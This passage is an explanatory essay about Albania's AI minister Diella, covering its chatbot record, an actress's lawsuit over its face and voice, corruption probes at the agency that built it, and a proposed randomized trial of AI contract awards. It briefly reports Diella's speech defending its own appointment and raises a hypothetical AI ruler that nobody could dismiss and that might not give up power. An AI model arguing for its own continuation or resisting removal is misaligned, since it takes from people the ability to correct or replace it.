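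As a chatbot, Diella had helped to issue about 36,600 documents, by official figures. Its best-known act as a minister was a speech to parliament defending its own appointment, delivered by an animated figure on a screen. Rama had said that contract decisions would move to Diella step by step. A speech and a plan are poor evidence of how well an AI awards contracts. A fair assessment would need a public record of which bids Diella had judged and whether any official had changed the results.

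Diella's on-screen figure had the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha. She said she had agreed to their use for the website's assistant but not for a minister, and asked for €1 million in compensation. According to the Greek news site Newsit, she sued the cabinet, the prime minister, the state information agency and a private company. She did not sue Diella, which has no money and can't be held liable in court. In early 2026 a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but agreed to hear the case.

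In December 2025 a court placed the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated claims that they had rigged public contracts. The investigation was still going on a year after Diella took office, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the AI minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. That is an accusation, not a court's finding, and corruption at the agency wouldn't prove that Diella had made a corrupt decision. Rama continued to defend the project, and told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that it made public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

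With Diella, a human government delegated work to AI. Rama chose the system and its tasks, his government could change it or switch it off, and Albanians could still vote him out. Diella is unlike Alexander's elected AI president or his godlike AI that nobody could dismiss. Albania's experience therefore can't show whether an AI with real authority would govern well or give up power if voters asked it to.

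Albania's use of Diella could still test a narrower claim, that AI makes a human government more honest. An AI can refuse every bribe and still award a contract to the wrong company if an official has written the requirements so that only one bidder can meet them. To find out whether Diella helps, Albania could randomly assign contracts to either the AI or the usual officials, have independent inspectors check the requirements in both groups, and compare the prices and the number of companies that bid.
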